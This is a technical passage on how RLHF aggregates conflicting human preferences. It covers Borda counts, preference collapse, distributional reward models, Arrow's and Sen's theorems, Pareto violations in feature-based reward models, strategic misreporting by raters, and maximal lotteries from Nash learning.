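Borda and mean utility agree under some conditions. Siththaranjan and colleagues split each rater's utility for a response into the mean over all raters and that rater's deviation from it. The two rankings match if the deviations are independent across responses and follow the same distribution for each response, provided that small differences between deviations are possible. These conditions fit raters who broadly agree but make random misjudgements of similar size about every response. They fail when one response divides people and another is liked by nearly everyone. In the 60/40 example,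 deviations range from −0.6 to 0.4 for the blunt joke, but only from −0.08 to 0.12 for the gentle one. The rankings can still match in such cases, because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

If raters gave numerical utilities instead of choices, least-squares regression would recover the mean utility. This requires raters to use the scale in the same way, and it gives more influence to those with extreme views. Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that catering to them could be dangerous. The Borda count limits their influence because raters can do no more against an option than rank it last.

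### How policy training magnifies a majority

Training the language model on these scores can turn a modest majority into near-total control over what the model writes.

Consider only the two jokes. A vote of 60 to 40 gives the blunt joke a lead of ln 1.5, or about 0.41 points. Under the formula for the best policy, the model's odds of writing the blunt joke are

(odds under the reference model) × e^(lead / β)

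where β is again the weight of the penalty. If the reference model writes both jokes equally often and β is 1, the odds are 1.5 to 1, so the model writes the blunt joke 60% of the time. With β at 0.1, the odds are 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, and the share is 98%. In the college example, if 80% of customers prefer not to read about the grant, the same penalty makes the odds against mentioning it about a million to one.

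*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case in which a trained model virtually ignores minority preferences. In the paper's opening example, people prefer one response to another by 51% to 49%. If training maximises the reward without any penalty, the model always produces the response that the 51% prefer.

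Their main concern, however, was the reference model, because the trained model inherits any imbalance in it even when the reward model is perfect and β is 1. The table shows how often the trained model would write the blunt joke.

| Blunt jokes from the reference model | With β at 1 | With β at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 86% |
| 50% | 60% | 98% |
| 90% | 93% | 99.8% |

A strong penalty keeps the trained model close to the reference model, while a weak one makes it give the majority's preferred response more often than the share of raters who prefer it. The trained model reliably matches the raters' split only when the penalty's weight, β, is 1 and the reference model is equally likely to give either response.

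That balance is rare in practice. Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of responses from two small language models and found that the reference model often gave one response nearly all of the pair's combined probability. They suspect that length is partly responsible, since a text's probability shrinks with every added word. The finding is therefore weaker evidence about opinions. A model can express the same view in thousands of ways, so a low probability for one text does not mean that the view is rare.

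Their remedy, preference matching, replaces the usual penalty with a bonus for variety. The bonus for each response is the negative logarithm of its probability under the model being trained, which makes the best policy's probabilities proportional to e^r. In the two-joke case, this gives 60/40 regardless of the reference model. On its own, the method made one of the models produce mostly unnatural text, so the team restricted the bonus to responses that are reasonably likely under the reference model. With this restricted version, the mismatch between the trained model's probabilities and those implied by the reward scores fell from 2.23 under standard training to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B, and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B.

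That measure compares the language model with the reward model, not with people. If the reward model has combined opposed preferences, matching its scores reproduces that combination. With all three responses from the example, preference matching would produce the blunt joke 38% of the time, the gentle joke 51% and the refusal 11%, although the refusal is nobody's first choice.

Matching the raters' split is also not obviously the right goal. With only the two jokes, a model that tells the blunt one 60% of the time and the gentle one 40% of the time has a mean utility of 0.71. That is better than the 0.60 from telling the blunt joke 98% of the time, but worse than the 0.88 from always telling the gentle one. The minority who cannot stand the blunt joke would still get it 60% of the time.

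Policy training magnifies the lead of whichever response the reward model scores highest, and that response may be a compromise. With β at 0.1, a balanced reference model and all three responses in the comparisons, the trained model tells the gentle joke about 95% of the time. If the developer leaves the refusal out of the comparisons, the trained model tells the blunt joke 98% of the time.

### Scoring responses with a range of values

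Since a single score hides disagreement, Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed giving each response a range of possible scores. Their method, distributional preference learning, comes in two versions. One gives each response a bell curve with a mean μ and a standard deviation s. The other, the categorical version, divides the scale into ten levels and gives each level a probability. In the bell-curve version, the predicted chance that a rater prefers y to z is

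Φ((μ(y) − μ(z)) / √(s(y)² + s(z)²))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Training adjusts the means and the spreads to fit the raters' choices. A response that divides raters should end up with a wide curve, however much data the developer collects.

The spread leads to a measure of how much hidden context affects a dataset, called explained variance or r²:

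r² = (variance of μ across responses) / (variance of μ across responses + average of s²)

A value of 1 means that the responses account for all the variation in utility. Lower values mean that more of the variation comes from something missing from the model's input.

The team tested the method on comparisons collected by Anthropic. Raters had judged half of the pairs by which response was more helpful and honest, and the other half by which was less harmful. A model trained on the combined data is not told which question a rater was answering, but the prompts originally indicated it because the two halves contained different kinds of request. The team therefore had GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, relabel a random half of the data according to the opposite question.

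With the bell-curve version, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined. The categorical version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41, respectively. Both versions detected the mixture without any information about which question each label answered. But r² for the same harmlessness data was 0.77 in one version and 0.53 in the other, so a single value is hard to interpret, and r² is more useful for comparing datasets under the same version.

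The researchers then used the spread to make the reward model more cautious. The cautious version judges a response by a score near the bottom of its range, the 1st percentile, instead of by its mean. They also collected pairs of responses to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a harmful answer out of a model, where one response was safe and the other complied. One prompt asked for a Wikipedia article about the tools needed to cut down a stop sign.

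| Training data and scoring rule | Unsafe response scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only, single score | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only, single score | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Combined, single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Combined, bell curve, mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Combined, bell curve, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Combined, categorical, mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Combined, categorical, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

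Under ordinary training, unsafe responses scored higher about 25% of the time. The cautious rule, used with the categorical version, reduced this to about 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell by two points. The improvement came from the caution, since using the mean of the same range did worse than a single score.

The experiment tested only reward models, and the team did not train a chatbot on their scores. The hidden disagreement was between two sets of instructions, half of them applied by a language model, so the test gives only indirect evidence about groups of people with different values. If developers had recorded which question each label answered, they could have trained two reward models and combined them deliberately.

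If the developer could learn the true range of utilities in the 60/40 example, a cautious rule would choose the gentle joke. Its lowest utility is 0.8, while each of the other two responses is worth nothing to some raters. But a rule based on the 1st percentile gives very small groups a lot of power. If two of the 100 raters gave the gentle joke a utility of zero, its cautious score would also fall to zero. The fitted range may not be the true one, because comparisons cannot generally reveal even the mean utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues left open when their method estimates the range accurately.

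### Learning from different types of rater

Shirali and colleagues asked what developers could learn if they knew more about who gave each label. They divided raters into types, each with its own scoring function, and assumed each type chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula. They aimed for a single model that maximises the average score across all raters.

Shirali and colleagues justify the average partly by what comparisons can reveal. Raising all of one type's scores by the same amount leaves its choices unchanged but can change which type appears worst off. A rule that maximises the lowest type's score can therefore give different answers for the same data. Under mild assumptions, only weighted sums avoid this problem. Shirali and colleagues see equal weight for each person as the natural choice, but they accept that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

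Standard training does not reach this target, even in a simple case. Suppose 90% of raters prefer one response by half a point, while the other 10% find it offensive and score it 10.5 points lower than the alternative. The alternative has the higher average score by 0.6 points. But the larger group chooses the offensive response 62% of the time and the smaller group almost never does, so that response wins 56% of all comparisons. A population in which everyone preferred it by 0.24 points would produce the same 56%. Without knowing who gave which label, a developer cannot tell the two populations apart. Shirali and colleagues proved that this problem affects any continuous formula for how people choose, including Bradley-Terry.

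Knowing which labels came from the same rater helps distinguish the two populations. If the same person judges the pair twice, the chance of choosing the offensive response both times is 31% in the uniform population (0.56 squared) and 35% in the divided one. That difference is small, so detecting it takes many labels. Shirali and colleagues showed how to estimate the variation between types without repeating every item, by training a model on pairs of comparisons in which the same person made both. They then used the estimate to correct direct preference optimization, though the correction is approximate and becomes less accurate as the types differ more. Halpern and colleagues describe other work in which two comparisons per rater are enough to identify the whole distribution of types, given further assumptions about how preferences are structured.

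The best case for the developer is a dataset in which every type judges every pair. Shirali and colleagues found a training formula that approaches the correct average as the data grow, but it uses only the pairs on which all the types agree. It works because of a convenient property of the Bradley-Terry formula. If type u's lead for y over z is d(u), then

(chance that all types choose y) / (chance that all types choose z) = e^(sum of d(u) over all types)

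The unanimous choices therefore give the total lead, and dividing it by the number of types gives the average. Using only unanimous choices discards a lot of data. If three types each choose at random, they agree on a quarter of pairs, and ten types agree on only one pair in 512. The team also proved that with more than three types, any formula of this general kind must discard the disagreements to get the right average. A developer who wants to use all the labels can instead train a separate reward model for each type and average their scores, but this takes more computing time and memory.

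The researchers tested the unanimity method by training Llama-3-8B on Anthropic's comparisons with labels from three simulated types of people, who preferred long, medium and short conversations. With standard training, the reward model agreed with the types' true average on 89.6% of test pairs, and direct preference optimization on 67.4%. With unanimous labels, the figures rose to 93.9% and 71.7%. The researchers simulated the three types' choices repeatedly for each pair until all three agreed, which would be expensive with real people. They could also measure this agreement with the true average only because they had written the types' scoring functions.

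The approach also assumes that people choose less consistently when they care less, because the formula infers the strength of a preference from how often someone goes against it. This is plausible when people find two responses hard to tell apart, but a person can also be completely consistent about something trivial, such as British spelling. In the 60/40 example, raters never waver, so the two groups would always disagree about which joke is better, and the only unanimous comparison would be the gentle joke over the refusal. Even with every label from both groups, the unanimity method would give no information about which joke to tell.

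## Fairness conditions that aggregation rules break

Majority votes, Borda counts and averages can each pick a different winner from the same raters' preferences, so a developer needs a way to choose between them. Social choice theorists usually write down conditions that a fair rule should meet and check which rules meet them. When there are two options, only majority rule meets May's conditions. With three or more, even a short list of reasonable conditions can be impossible to satisfy together. Some reward models can also reverse a preference that every rater shares.

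### Majority cycles

Suppose three raters rank the blunt joke (a), the gentle joke (b) and the refusal (c) differently from the raters in the 60/40 example.

| Rater | Ranking |
|---|---|
| First | a, b, c |
| Second | b, c, a |
| Third | c, a, b |

Two of the three raters prefer response a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a. The majority's preferences form a Condorcet cycle even though each rater's ranking is consistent. Whichever response the developer picks, two raters would prefer the same alternative.

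Bradley-Terry scores cannot reproduce a cycle of majority preferences. A two-thirds majority corresponds to a lead of about 0.69 points, so if a leads b by 0.69 and b leads c by 0.69, a must lead c by 1.39. But in the cycle two-thirds of voters prefer c to a, which would require c to lead a by 0.69. The best fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts an even split on every pair.

*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) includes a less symmetrical cycle in a table of voting rules. Thirty percent of raters rank three outputs 1, 2, 3, while 45% rank them 2, 3, 1 and 25% rank them 3, 1, 2. Output 1 beats output 2 with 55% of the vote, output 2 beats output 3 with 75%, and output 3 beats output 1 with 70%. The Borda counts are 0.425, 0.6 and 0.475, so a reward model with unrestricted scores would favour output 2, although most raters prefer output 1 to it.

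How often cycles occur depends on how raters differ. In the simplest model, each rater's ranking is drawn independently, with every ranking equally likely. Three raters then produce a cycle over three responses about 5.6% of the time, and a very large pool does so just under 9% of the time. More responses make cycles much more likely. Three hundred responses can be split into 100 sets of three, and the chance that three random raters produce no cycle in any of these sets is about 0.3%.

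*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* states that a cycle becomes almost certain as the pool of annotators grows, citing a 2025 paper by Liu and colleagues, *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*. In the random model, this can happen only if the number of responses also grows, because the chance of a cycle among three responses never exceeds about 9%, however many annotators there are.

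Real raters also agree far more than random ones. If everyone has an ideal length for an answer and likes answers less the further they are from it, majority votes over length will not cycle. Cycles are also impossible when more than half the raters share a ranking, as in the 60/40 example, because the majority votes then reproduce that ranking. Cycles are therefore a separate problem from the treatment of a persistent minority, which suffers because a single bloc controls the outcome.

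### Arrow's theorem

In 1951, the American economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any rule could turn individual rankings into a collective ranking while meeting these conditions:

- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- **Transitivity:** if the collective ranking places x at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, it places x at least as high as z.
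- **Pareto:** if everyone prefers x to y, the collective ranking places x above y.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the collective order of x and y depends only on how each person ranks those two.
- **No dictator:** there is no one person whose preferences always prevail.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five when there are three or more options. Familiar rules each give up a different one:

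| Rule | Condition it breaks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Head-to-head majorities | Transitivity | The three raters' votes form a cycle |
| Borda count | Independence | In the 60/40 example, removing the refusal changes which joke wins |
| Copying one rater | No dictator | The other raters' views have no effect |
| A ranking fixed in advance | Pareto | The order stays the same even if every rater opposes it |

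The standard proof uses a cycle like the one above. A group is decisive if the collective ranking places x above y whenever all the group's members do. The Pareto condition makes the group of all raters decisive. Suppose we divide any decisive group into two parts. The first part ranks the responses a, b, c, the second ranks them b, c, a, and everyone outside the group ranks them c, a, b.

The whole decisive group prefers b to c, so the collective ranking must place b above c. If it also places a above c, the first part has prevailed against everyone else on that pair. Otherwise, transitivity requires b to be above a, and the second part has prevailed against everyone else on that pair. By independence, the same part would prevail on its pair whatever people thought of the third response, and a further argument extends its power to all pairs. One of the two parts is therefore decisive on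 its own. Repeating the division eventually leaves a single decisive person, the dictator.

A real voting system can avoid having a dictator by giving up one of the theorem's other conditions. Independence may be the easiest to give up. In the 60/40 example, including the refusal let the Borda count reflect that the 40 disliked the blunt joke more than the 60 disliked the gentle one.

### Sen's liberal paradox

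Amartya Sen proved that no rule can work for all possible rankings, respect every unanimous preference and guarantee even a few individual rights. The rights he considered let at least two people each decide alone between one pair of options, such as whether their own walls are pink or white.

Mishra adapts the paradox to a model that must describe a political party in one of three ways: as fascist, as not fascist, or as having a complicated agenda that fits neither description. Two raters rank these outputs as follows:

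| Rater | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Complicated | Fascist | Not fascist |
| B | Not fascist | Complicated | Fascist |

Suppose rater A has the right to decide between the answers "fascist" and "not fascist", and rater B between "not fascist" and "complicated". A prefers "fascist", which rules out "not fascist", and B prefers "not fascist", which rules out "complicated". Both raters prefer "complicated" to "fascist", so the Pareto condition rules out "fascist" too, and the model has no permissible answer left.

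Mishra's version lets B decide both of the choices it discusses. This produces no contradiction, because the model can call the party "not fascist" without violating B's rights or a unanimous preference. Dividing the rights between A and B restores the conflict from Sen's original example, where one person wants to read *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and a prude objects.

The corrected example is still a little artificial. A person's wall colour is mostly their own business, but what a model tells the public about a party affects many people, so neither A nor B has an obvious right to decide it.

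### What applies to AI training

Mishra concludes from the two theorems that no unique voting rule can align a model democratically, and that every model trained with RLHF will conflict with each user's preferences in some respect. Part of the argument holds. Because a reward model's scores are numbers, its ranking is always transitive, and it does not copy a single rater. Its ranking also follows unanimous preferences if its scores are unrestricted. Arrow's theorem therefore implies that it breaks independence, as the Borda count does.

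Despite Arrow's theorem, a developer can still have good reasons to prefer one aggregation rule over another, such as expecting raters to have very unequal stakes. Sen's theorem shows only that rights and unanimity conflict for some possible rankings, so users of a particular model may not experience such a conflict.

Arrow's theorem also assumes that the rule uses only rankings. If developers knew everyone's utilities and could compare them between people, ranking responses by mean utility would respect unanimity without a dictator. In the 60/40 example, the mean utilities of the gentle joke (0.88) and the blunt joke (0.6) would stay the same with or without the refusal as an option.

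Reward scores do not escape the theorem just because they are numerical, since training derives them from choices. Inconsistent choices reveal something about how strongly people care only if people waver more when they care less, as Shirali and colleagues assumed. If raters never waver, the theorem applies in full.

Both theorems also assume one outcome for everybody. A language model can choose between responses at random, as in the maximal lotteries discussed in the next section, or respond differently to different users. If A and B are users asking privately, each can get an answer they prefer, which removes much of the conflict in Sen's paradox. Mishra similarly recommends building models for narrower groups and purposes.

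Mishra also wants developers to publish their voting rules alongside their models, which OpenAI did not do for GPT-4. This is sensible advice even without the impossibility theorems, because two companies could collect identical judgements, combine them differently, and train models that behave differently as a result.

### Rewards built from features

Arrow's theorem allows a rule to respect unanimous preferences if it gives up another of the theorem's conditions. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) showed in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that ordinary reward training may fail to respect even unanimous preferences. Their result concerns reward models that cannot give every response its best-fitting score.

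A typical reward model first converts a prompt and response into a list of numbers, called features. Its final layer then multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Ge and colleagues treat the features as fixed, so training adjusts only the weights:

r(y) = θ₁x₁(y) + θ₂x₂(y) + … + θ_d x_d(y)

Here x₁(y) to x_d(y) are the features of response y, and θ₁ to θ_d are the weights. The model must represent everyone's preferences using the same features, which limits the rankings it can produce.

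Suppose the only feature in the 60/40 example is bluntness, which is 0 for the refusal, 1 for the gentle joke and 2 for the blunt joke. A positive weight ranks the blunt joke first and the refusal last, and a negative weight reverses the order, so no weight puts the gentle joke first. Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to all the comparisons gives a weight of about 0.58, so the blunt joke wins. When each response could have its own score, the gentle joke won on the same comparisons.

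One might blame this result on the 40 raters, whose ranking a single feature cannot express. Ge and colleagues rule out that explanation by assuming that every rater's ranking follows from some set of weights. They then test reward training against two conditions:

- **Pareto optimality:** if every rater prefers y to z, the reward model scores y above z.
- **Pairwise majority consistency:** if a single ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and some set of weights can produce that ranking, the reward model produces it.

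Ge and colleagues proved that, apart from some trivial cases, every training method that minimises the sum of a convex loss over all comparisons breaks both conditions for some raters and responses, even if every rater compares every pair. A convex loss is one whose slope never decreases. The loss used with the Bradley-Terry formula is convex, as are most common alternatives.

### How training can reverse a unanimous preference

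The proof starts from three responses, u, v and w, with two features each.

| Response | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
| u | 2 | 1 |
| v | 1 | 1 |
| w | 0 | 0 |

Suppose two-thirds of raters rank u first, v second and w third, and the others rank them in reverse. Raters then split two to one on every pair. The best Bradley-Terry fit places v halfway between u and w, with scores of about 0.94 for u, 0.47 for v and 0 for w. The only weights that give these scores are 0.47 on the first feature and 0 on the second.

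The reward model has learned weights of about 0.47 for the first feature and 0 for the second, even though some raters may care a great deal about the second. The raters' rankings would fit, for example, weights of 1 and 3 for the majority and −1 and 0 for the minority. Under those weights, a new response w′ that is almost identical to w, with features of −0.01 and 0.005, is worth 0.005 to the majority and 0.01 to the minority. Since w is worth 0 to both groups, every rater prefers w′. But the reward model gives w′ a score of roughly −0.005 and ranks it below w.

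In the full proof, Ge and colleagues add a near-copy of each of the three responses. This repeats the original comparisons in equal proportion, so the best weights barely change if the copies are close enough. The same example breaks pairwise majority consistency, because the features can express the majority's ranking, which places w′ above w.

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains how a tiny difference that every rater cares about can be outweighed. When raters disagree, large score differences increase the training loss because they make one side's choices look very unlikely. The disagreement therefore limits how large the weights can grow, as if their total size were fixed. Comparisons between very different responses have more influence over how that total is divided, which can leave too little weight on the tiny difference.

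The reversal in the proof concerns two nearly identical responses, so it would hardly matter to anyone. Ge and colleagues describe their results as theoretical and did not measure how often such reversals happen in real reward models. Still, the theorem rules out any general guarantee that ordinary training will respect a preference everyone shares.

### Why the Borda result still holds

Siththaranjan and colleagues' result, that fitted scores follow the Borda count, assumes unrestricted scores, meaning that training can raise one response's score without changing any other. Under this assumption, the scores respect unanimous preferences. If everyone prefers w′ to w, then everyone who prefers w to some third response also prefers w′ to it, so w′ has a higher Borda count and receives a higher score.

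With fixed features, raising the score of w′ means changing weights that also affect u and v, so the model may fit the other comparisons better by getting the unanimous one wrong. Pairwise majority consistency fails even with unrestricted scores, because the Borda count ranks the gentle joke above the blunt one.

### A rule that meets both conditions

According to Ge and colleagues, training only on the majority's choice for each pair restores pairwise majority consistency but not Pareto optimality. They proved that with fixed features, no rule that uses only the winner of each pair can guarantee Pareto optimality. The features sometimes force such a rule to overrule a majority, and because it treats unanimous and narrow votes the same, it may overrule a unanimous one.

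They therefore designed a rule called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. It uses each response's Copeland score, or number of head-to-head wins, and works as follows:

1. Require every response that all raters prefer to another to rank above it.
2. Among the responses that some set of weights can place first under this requirement, choose the one with the highest Copeland score.
3. Keep that response in first place and fill the second place in the same way.
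4. Continue until every response has a place.

The rule meets both conditions. It also puts a response first whenever more than half the raters do, and keeps a winning response first if a rater moves it up. A computer can run the rule efficiently, in a number of steps that grows with the square of the number of responses. The developer needs to know only which pairs of responses all raters rank the same way and which response wins each of the other pairs, and could estimate both from a sample of raters.

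A voting rule can lose some of its good properties when it is adapted to fixed features. The Kemeny rule chooses the ranking with the fewest disagreements with individual raters. Ge and colleagues found, for example, that this rule no longer always respects unanimous preferences when it can choose only from rankings that the features allow.

### Larger models and better-balanced data

Unanimous preferences can still lose under more flexible reward models. Hollender and Kraiczy showed this for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree and for neural networks with one hidden layer of fixed width and limits on their weights. Their polynomial examples need only two features and three voters, but the number of responses grows with the degree, from eight for a quadratic reward to 112 for degree 10. This suggests that flexibility removes the simplest failures but does not rule out more complicated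 ones.

Hollender and Kraiczy apply the theory mainly to training with written principles, treating each principle as a voter. A failure of Pareto optimality would then mean that one response is more helpful, more honest and less harmful than another but gets a lower reward. Such a failure is arguably more worrying here than when the voters are a crowd of people, because a few principles will often agree on a comparison, while large numbers of people rarely do.

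Hollender and Kraiczy also found a way to protect unanimous preferences without changing the training loss. It works for linear rewards if the feature differences between compared responses point in every direction equally often and all have the same length. Developers can equalise the lengths by rescaling the differences. Covering all directions evenly is harder and may require collecting new comparisons or giving some comparisons more weight. Hollender and Kraiczy proved the result for perfectly even data and did not test it on a real dataset.

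Perfectly even data still do not guarantee pairwise majority consistency. This contradicts *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff*, which credits Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy with a reweighting of the loss that enforces it. Their paper, *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026), attributes a reweighting based on majorities to *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (2025) by Xiao, Shi and colleagues. That method makes the reward model follow the Copeland rule, but it assumes unrestricted scores.

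The 2025 paper also defends standard training. According to later papers, Xiao, Shi and colleagues proved that RLHF agrees with pairwise majorities if only one person labels each comparison. That person's label is then automatically the majority's choice, so the Borda and Copeland scores agree. Most comparisons in InstructGPT's data had a single label.

But the majority in such a dataset may differ from the majority of people. Suppose a separately drawn random rater from the 60/40 example labels each pair of responses. The three labels match the majority's ranking only 36% of the time, and they form a cycle 24% of the time. A real model learns from many prompts, which may average out some of this randomness, but agreeing with one label per pair is still a much weaker condition than agreeing with the population.

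### When finer distinctions expose more conflict

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* examines the features a reward model uses. A model with very coarse features treats different responses as identical, so it misses distinctions that people care about. Finer features remove this error, but they can reveal preference cycles that no set of scores can fit.

The paper divides a reward model's avoidable error into two parts, one for each problem. Adding features reduces the first part but can raise a lower bound on the second. Training the features and scores together does not reliably find the best balance. In tests on simulated data, joke ratings, sushi rankings and judgements of chatbot dialogues, the total error was often lowest with an intermediate number of features.

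The total error measures how well the model predicts pooled choices, not how fairly it treats anyone. Merging the blunt and gentle jokes into one category would eliminate the conflict between them, but only because the model could no longer distinguish the 40 raters' favourite response from the one they strongly dislike.

### Testing the conditions on real rankings

Nasipuri and colleagues tried to enforce both conditions directly. They let each response's score depart from the weighted sum of its features by a small amount, called slack, and looked for the least total slack needed to satisfy every unanimous and majority preference. If majorities form a cycle, the method drops enough majority preferences to break it but keeps all the unanimous ones. Unlike Ge and colleagues' rule, it works even if the features cannot express the raters' own rankings.

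New responses have no slack, so a working reward model would have to rely on the weights alone. The researchers therefore added a penalty for every preference that the weights alone get wrong. They tested this version on votes in which five people ranked four statements written by a language model. Each trial combined 500 votes, with 768 features for each of the 2,000 statements. The table shows how many preferences the weights reversed.

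| Method | Unanimous preferences reversed | Other majority preferences reversed | All preferences reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, linear rewards | 2.24% | 22.71% | 17.51% |
| Slack with a penalty for errors | 0.44% | 1.72% | 1.39% |

The new method was also about four times as fast. The Bradley-Terry result is evidence that reversals of unanimous preferences can occur with real rankings, not only in constructed examples. But "unanimous" means that five people agreed, and the researchers counted reversals on the same comparisons they had used to fit the weights. With so many features, a model can fit those comparisons closely and still do badly on new ones, so the test does not show which method would make a better reward model.

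### Majority consistency protects majorities

Pairwise majority consistency does not protect minorities. In the 60/40 example, it requires a model to adopt the majority's entire ranking, which puts the blunt joke first. Ge and colleagues' repaired rule produces the same ranking. The Borda count breaks the condition by choosing the gentle joke, which has a much higher mean utility.

Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that the condition is always desirable. If 51% of voters share one set of weights and 49% share another, a consistent reward model must follow the 51% group completely. If that group's share fell by two percentage points, the model would switch to the other group. They suggest that a compromise between the two may be better in many cases.

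Pareto optimality gives minorities little protection. It prevents a model from overriding a minority's preference when everyone else shares it, but it has no effect when the groups disagree. A developer who wants to protect the minority in a disagreement needs another condition.

### Why raters might exaggerate

These conditions also assume that raters report their preferences honestly. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite showed that voters can sometimes gain by lying under any rule that picks a single winner without using chance and allows at least three options to win. The only exceptions are rules that let one voter dictate the outcome.

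The Borda count makes it easy to find a useful lie, because it uses every place in a ranking. A rater can help a favourite by ranking its strongest rival last, even if the rater really considers that rival a close second. In the 60/40 example, the blunt joke wins if at least 21 of the 60 rank the gentle joke last. If all 60 do so, the 40 can retaliate by ranking the refusal above the gentle joke. The refusal then wins with a Borda count of 0.7, against 0.6 for the blunt joke and 0.2 for the gentle one. The 40 prefer the refusal to the blunt joke, but all 100 raters prefer the gentle joke to the refusal.

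Averaging people's priorities has a similar weakness. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) studies a proposal for using the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which millions of people judged whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable accident. The proposal represents each person's priorities as a list of weights, or preference vector, and the car follows the average of these vectors.

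The analysis considers two groups whose members all have the same priorities as the rest of their group. Each group's vector is an arrow of the same length, and the angle between the arrows measures how much they disagree. At 0° they agree on every case, at 90° on half, and at 180° on none. Applying this model to minorities of 40% and 30% gives the following results when everyone is honest:

| Angle between the groups | Share of cases in dispute | Disputes won by a 40% minority | Disputes won by a 30% minority |
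|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 39% | 28% |
| 120° | 67% | 34% | 21% |
| 150° | 83% | 26% | 13% |
| 170° | 94% | 11% | 4% |

The minority always wins less than its proportional share, and the shortfall grows as the groups disagree more. Opposed priorities cancel out, and what remains mostly reflects the majority's priorities. The minority still does better than under a majority vote on each case, which it would always lose.

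The minority loses that advantage if people report their priorities strategically. Whatever vector the minority reports, the majority can exaggerate in the opposite direction so that the average matches the majority's true priorities. For example, if the minority is 40% of the population and reports a vector at right angles to the majority's true one, the majority can cancel this by reporting a vector about 42° to the other side of its true one.

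Feffer and colleagues proved that the majority wins every dispute in any pure equilibrium, where each group settles on one report and neither can do better by changing it. With a 40% minority, such an equilibrium exists only when the angle between the groups is less than about 138°. When the groups are closer to being opposites, at least one can always do better by changing its report, so there is no stable outcome.

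Feffer and colleagues argue informally that individuals would exaggerate in the same way without organising, if they knew the sizes of the groups and the direction of the average. Contractors who label chatbot responses rarely know these things, and they cannot submit a vector directly. The result is more relevant to a public consultation in which well-informed groups know that their answers will shape a model.

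Taking the median of each weight separately, instead of the average, lets the majority win every dispute even when everyone is honest. Feffer and colleagues also consider random dictatorship, which adopts the vector of one person chosen at random. Nobody has a reason to lie, and a 40% minority has a 40% chance of getting its way. But a single draw could settle how every car behaves, and Gibbard called such methods unattractive because they leave too much to chance. In the 60/40 example, one draw would have a 60% chance of producing a model that always tells the blunt joke and a 40% chance of producing one that always tells the gentle joke.

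## Training by head-to-head majorities

A random dictatorship can give the decision to someone most raters disagree with. A developer could instead follow the majority where it has a clear favourite and choose at random only where it doesn't. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method that, in its simplest form, does this.

### A game between two policies

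A reward model scores one response at a time. Munos and colleagues instead train a preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and estimates the share of people who would prefer the first. Because it doesn't give each response a single score, a preference model can represent a majority cycle. It also depends less on which responses the developer sampled. For example, 60% of raters prefer the blunt joke to the gentle one no matter how many refusals the dataset contains. A model trained on limited data may still be less accurate about rare pairs.

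The method then sets up a game in which two players each choose a policy. Both policies respond to the same prompt, and the first player's payoff is the share of people who prefer the first policy's response:

P(π ≻ π′) = Σ π(y) · π′(y′) · P(y ≻ y′), summed over all pairs of responses y and y′

The second player receives the rest. Since both players have the same options, neither can guarantee more than half. The solution is a policy that gets at least half against every opponent. When both players use it, neither can gain by switching, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium.

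### Maximal lotteries

Voting theorists already knew this solution. Germain Kreweras described it in 1965 and Peter Fishburn analysed it in 1984 under the name maximal lottery, where a lottery is a list of probabilities for the options. Let M(y, z) be the number of people who prefer y to z minus the number who prefer z to y. A lottery p is maximal if, for every other lottery q,

Σ p(y) · M(y, z) · q(z) ≥ 0

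Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) proved in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* that Nash learning without a closeness penalty produces a maximal lottery. This is because, among n people with strict preferences, the share who prefer y to z is 1/2 + M(y, z)/(2n). A policy therefore gets at least half of the preferences exactly when its expected margin is at least zero. The result also holds if people who are indifferent pick at random.

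A lottery is maximal if no single response beats it, since a mixture of responses can't beat it unless one of those responses does. In the three-rater cycle from the previous section, a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by one vote. Let p(a), p(b) and p(c) be the lottery's probabilities.

- Against a, the lottery gains when it draws c and loses when it draws b, so p(c) must be at least p(b).
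- Against b, it gains from a and loses from c, so p(a) must be at least p(c).
- Against c, it gains from b and loses from a, so p(b) must be at least p(a).

All three conditions hold only if the probabilities are equal, so the model gives each response a third of the time.

When the margins in a cycle are unequal, the maximal lottery gives the outputs unequal probabilities. In Mishra's example, output 1 beats output 2 by 10 percentage points, output 2 beats output 3 by 50, and output 3 beats output 1 by 40. The lottery gives outputs 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%, respectively. Each output's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so it may not match the share of raters who rank that output first. Output 1 appears half the time although only 30% of raters rank it first.

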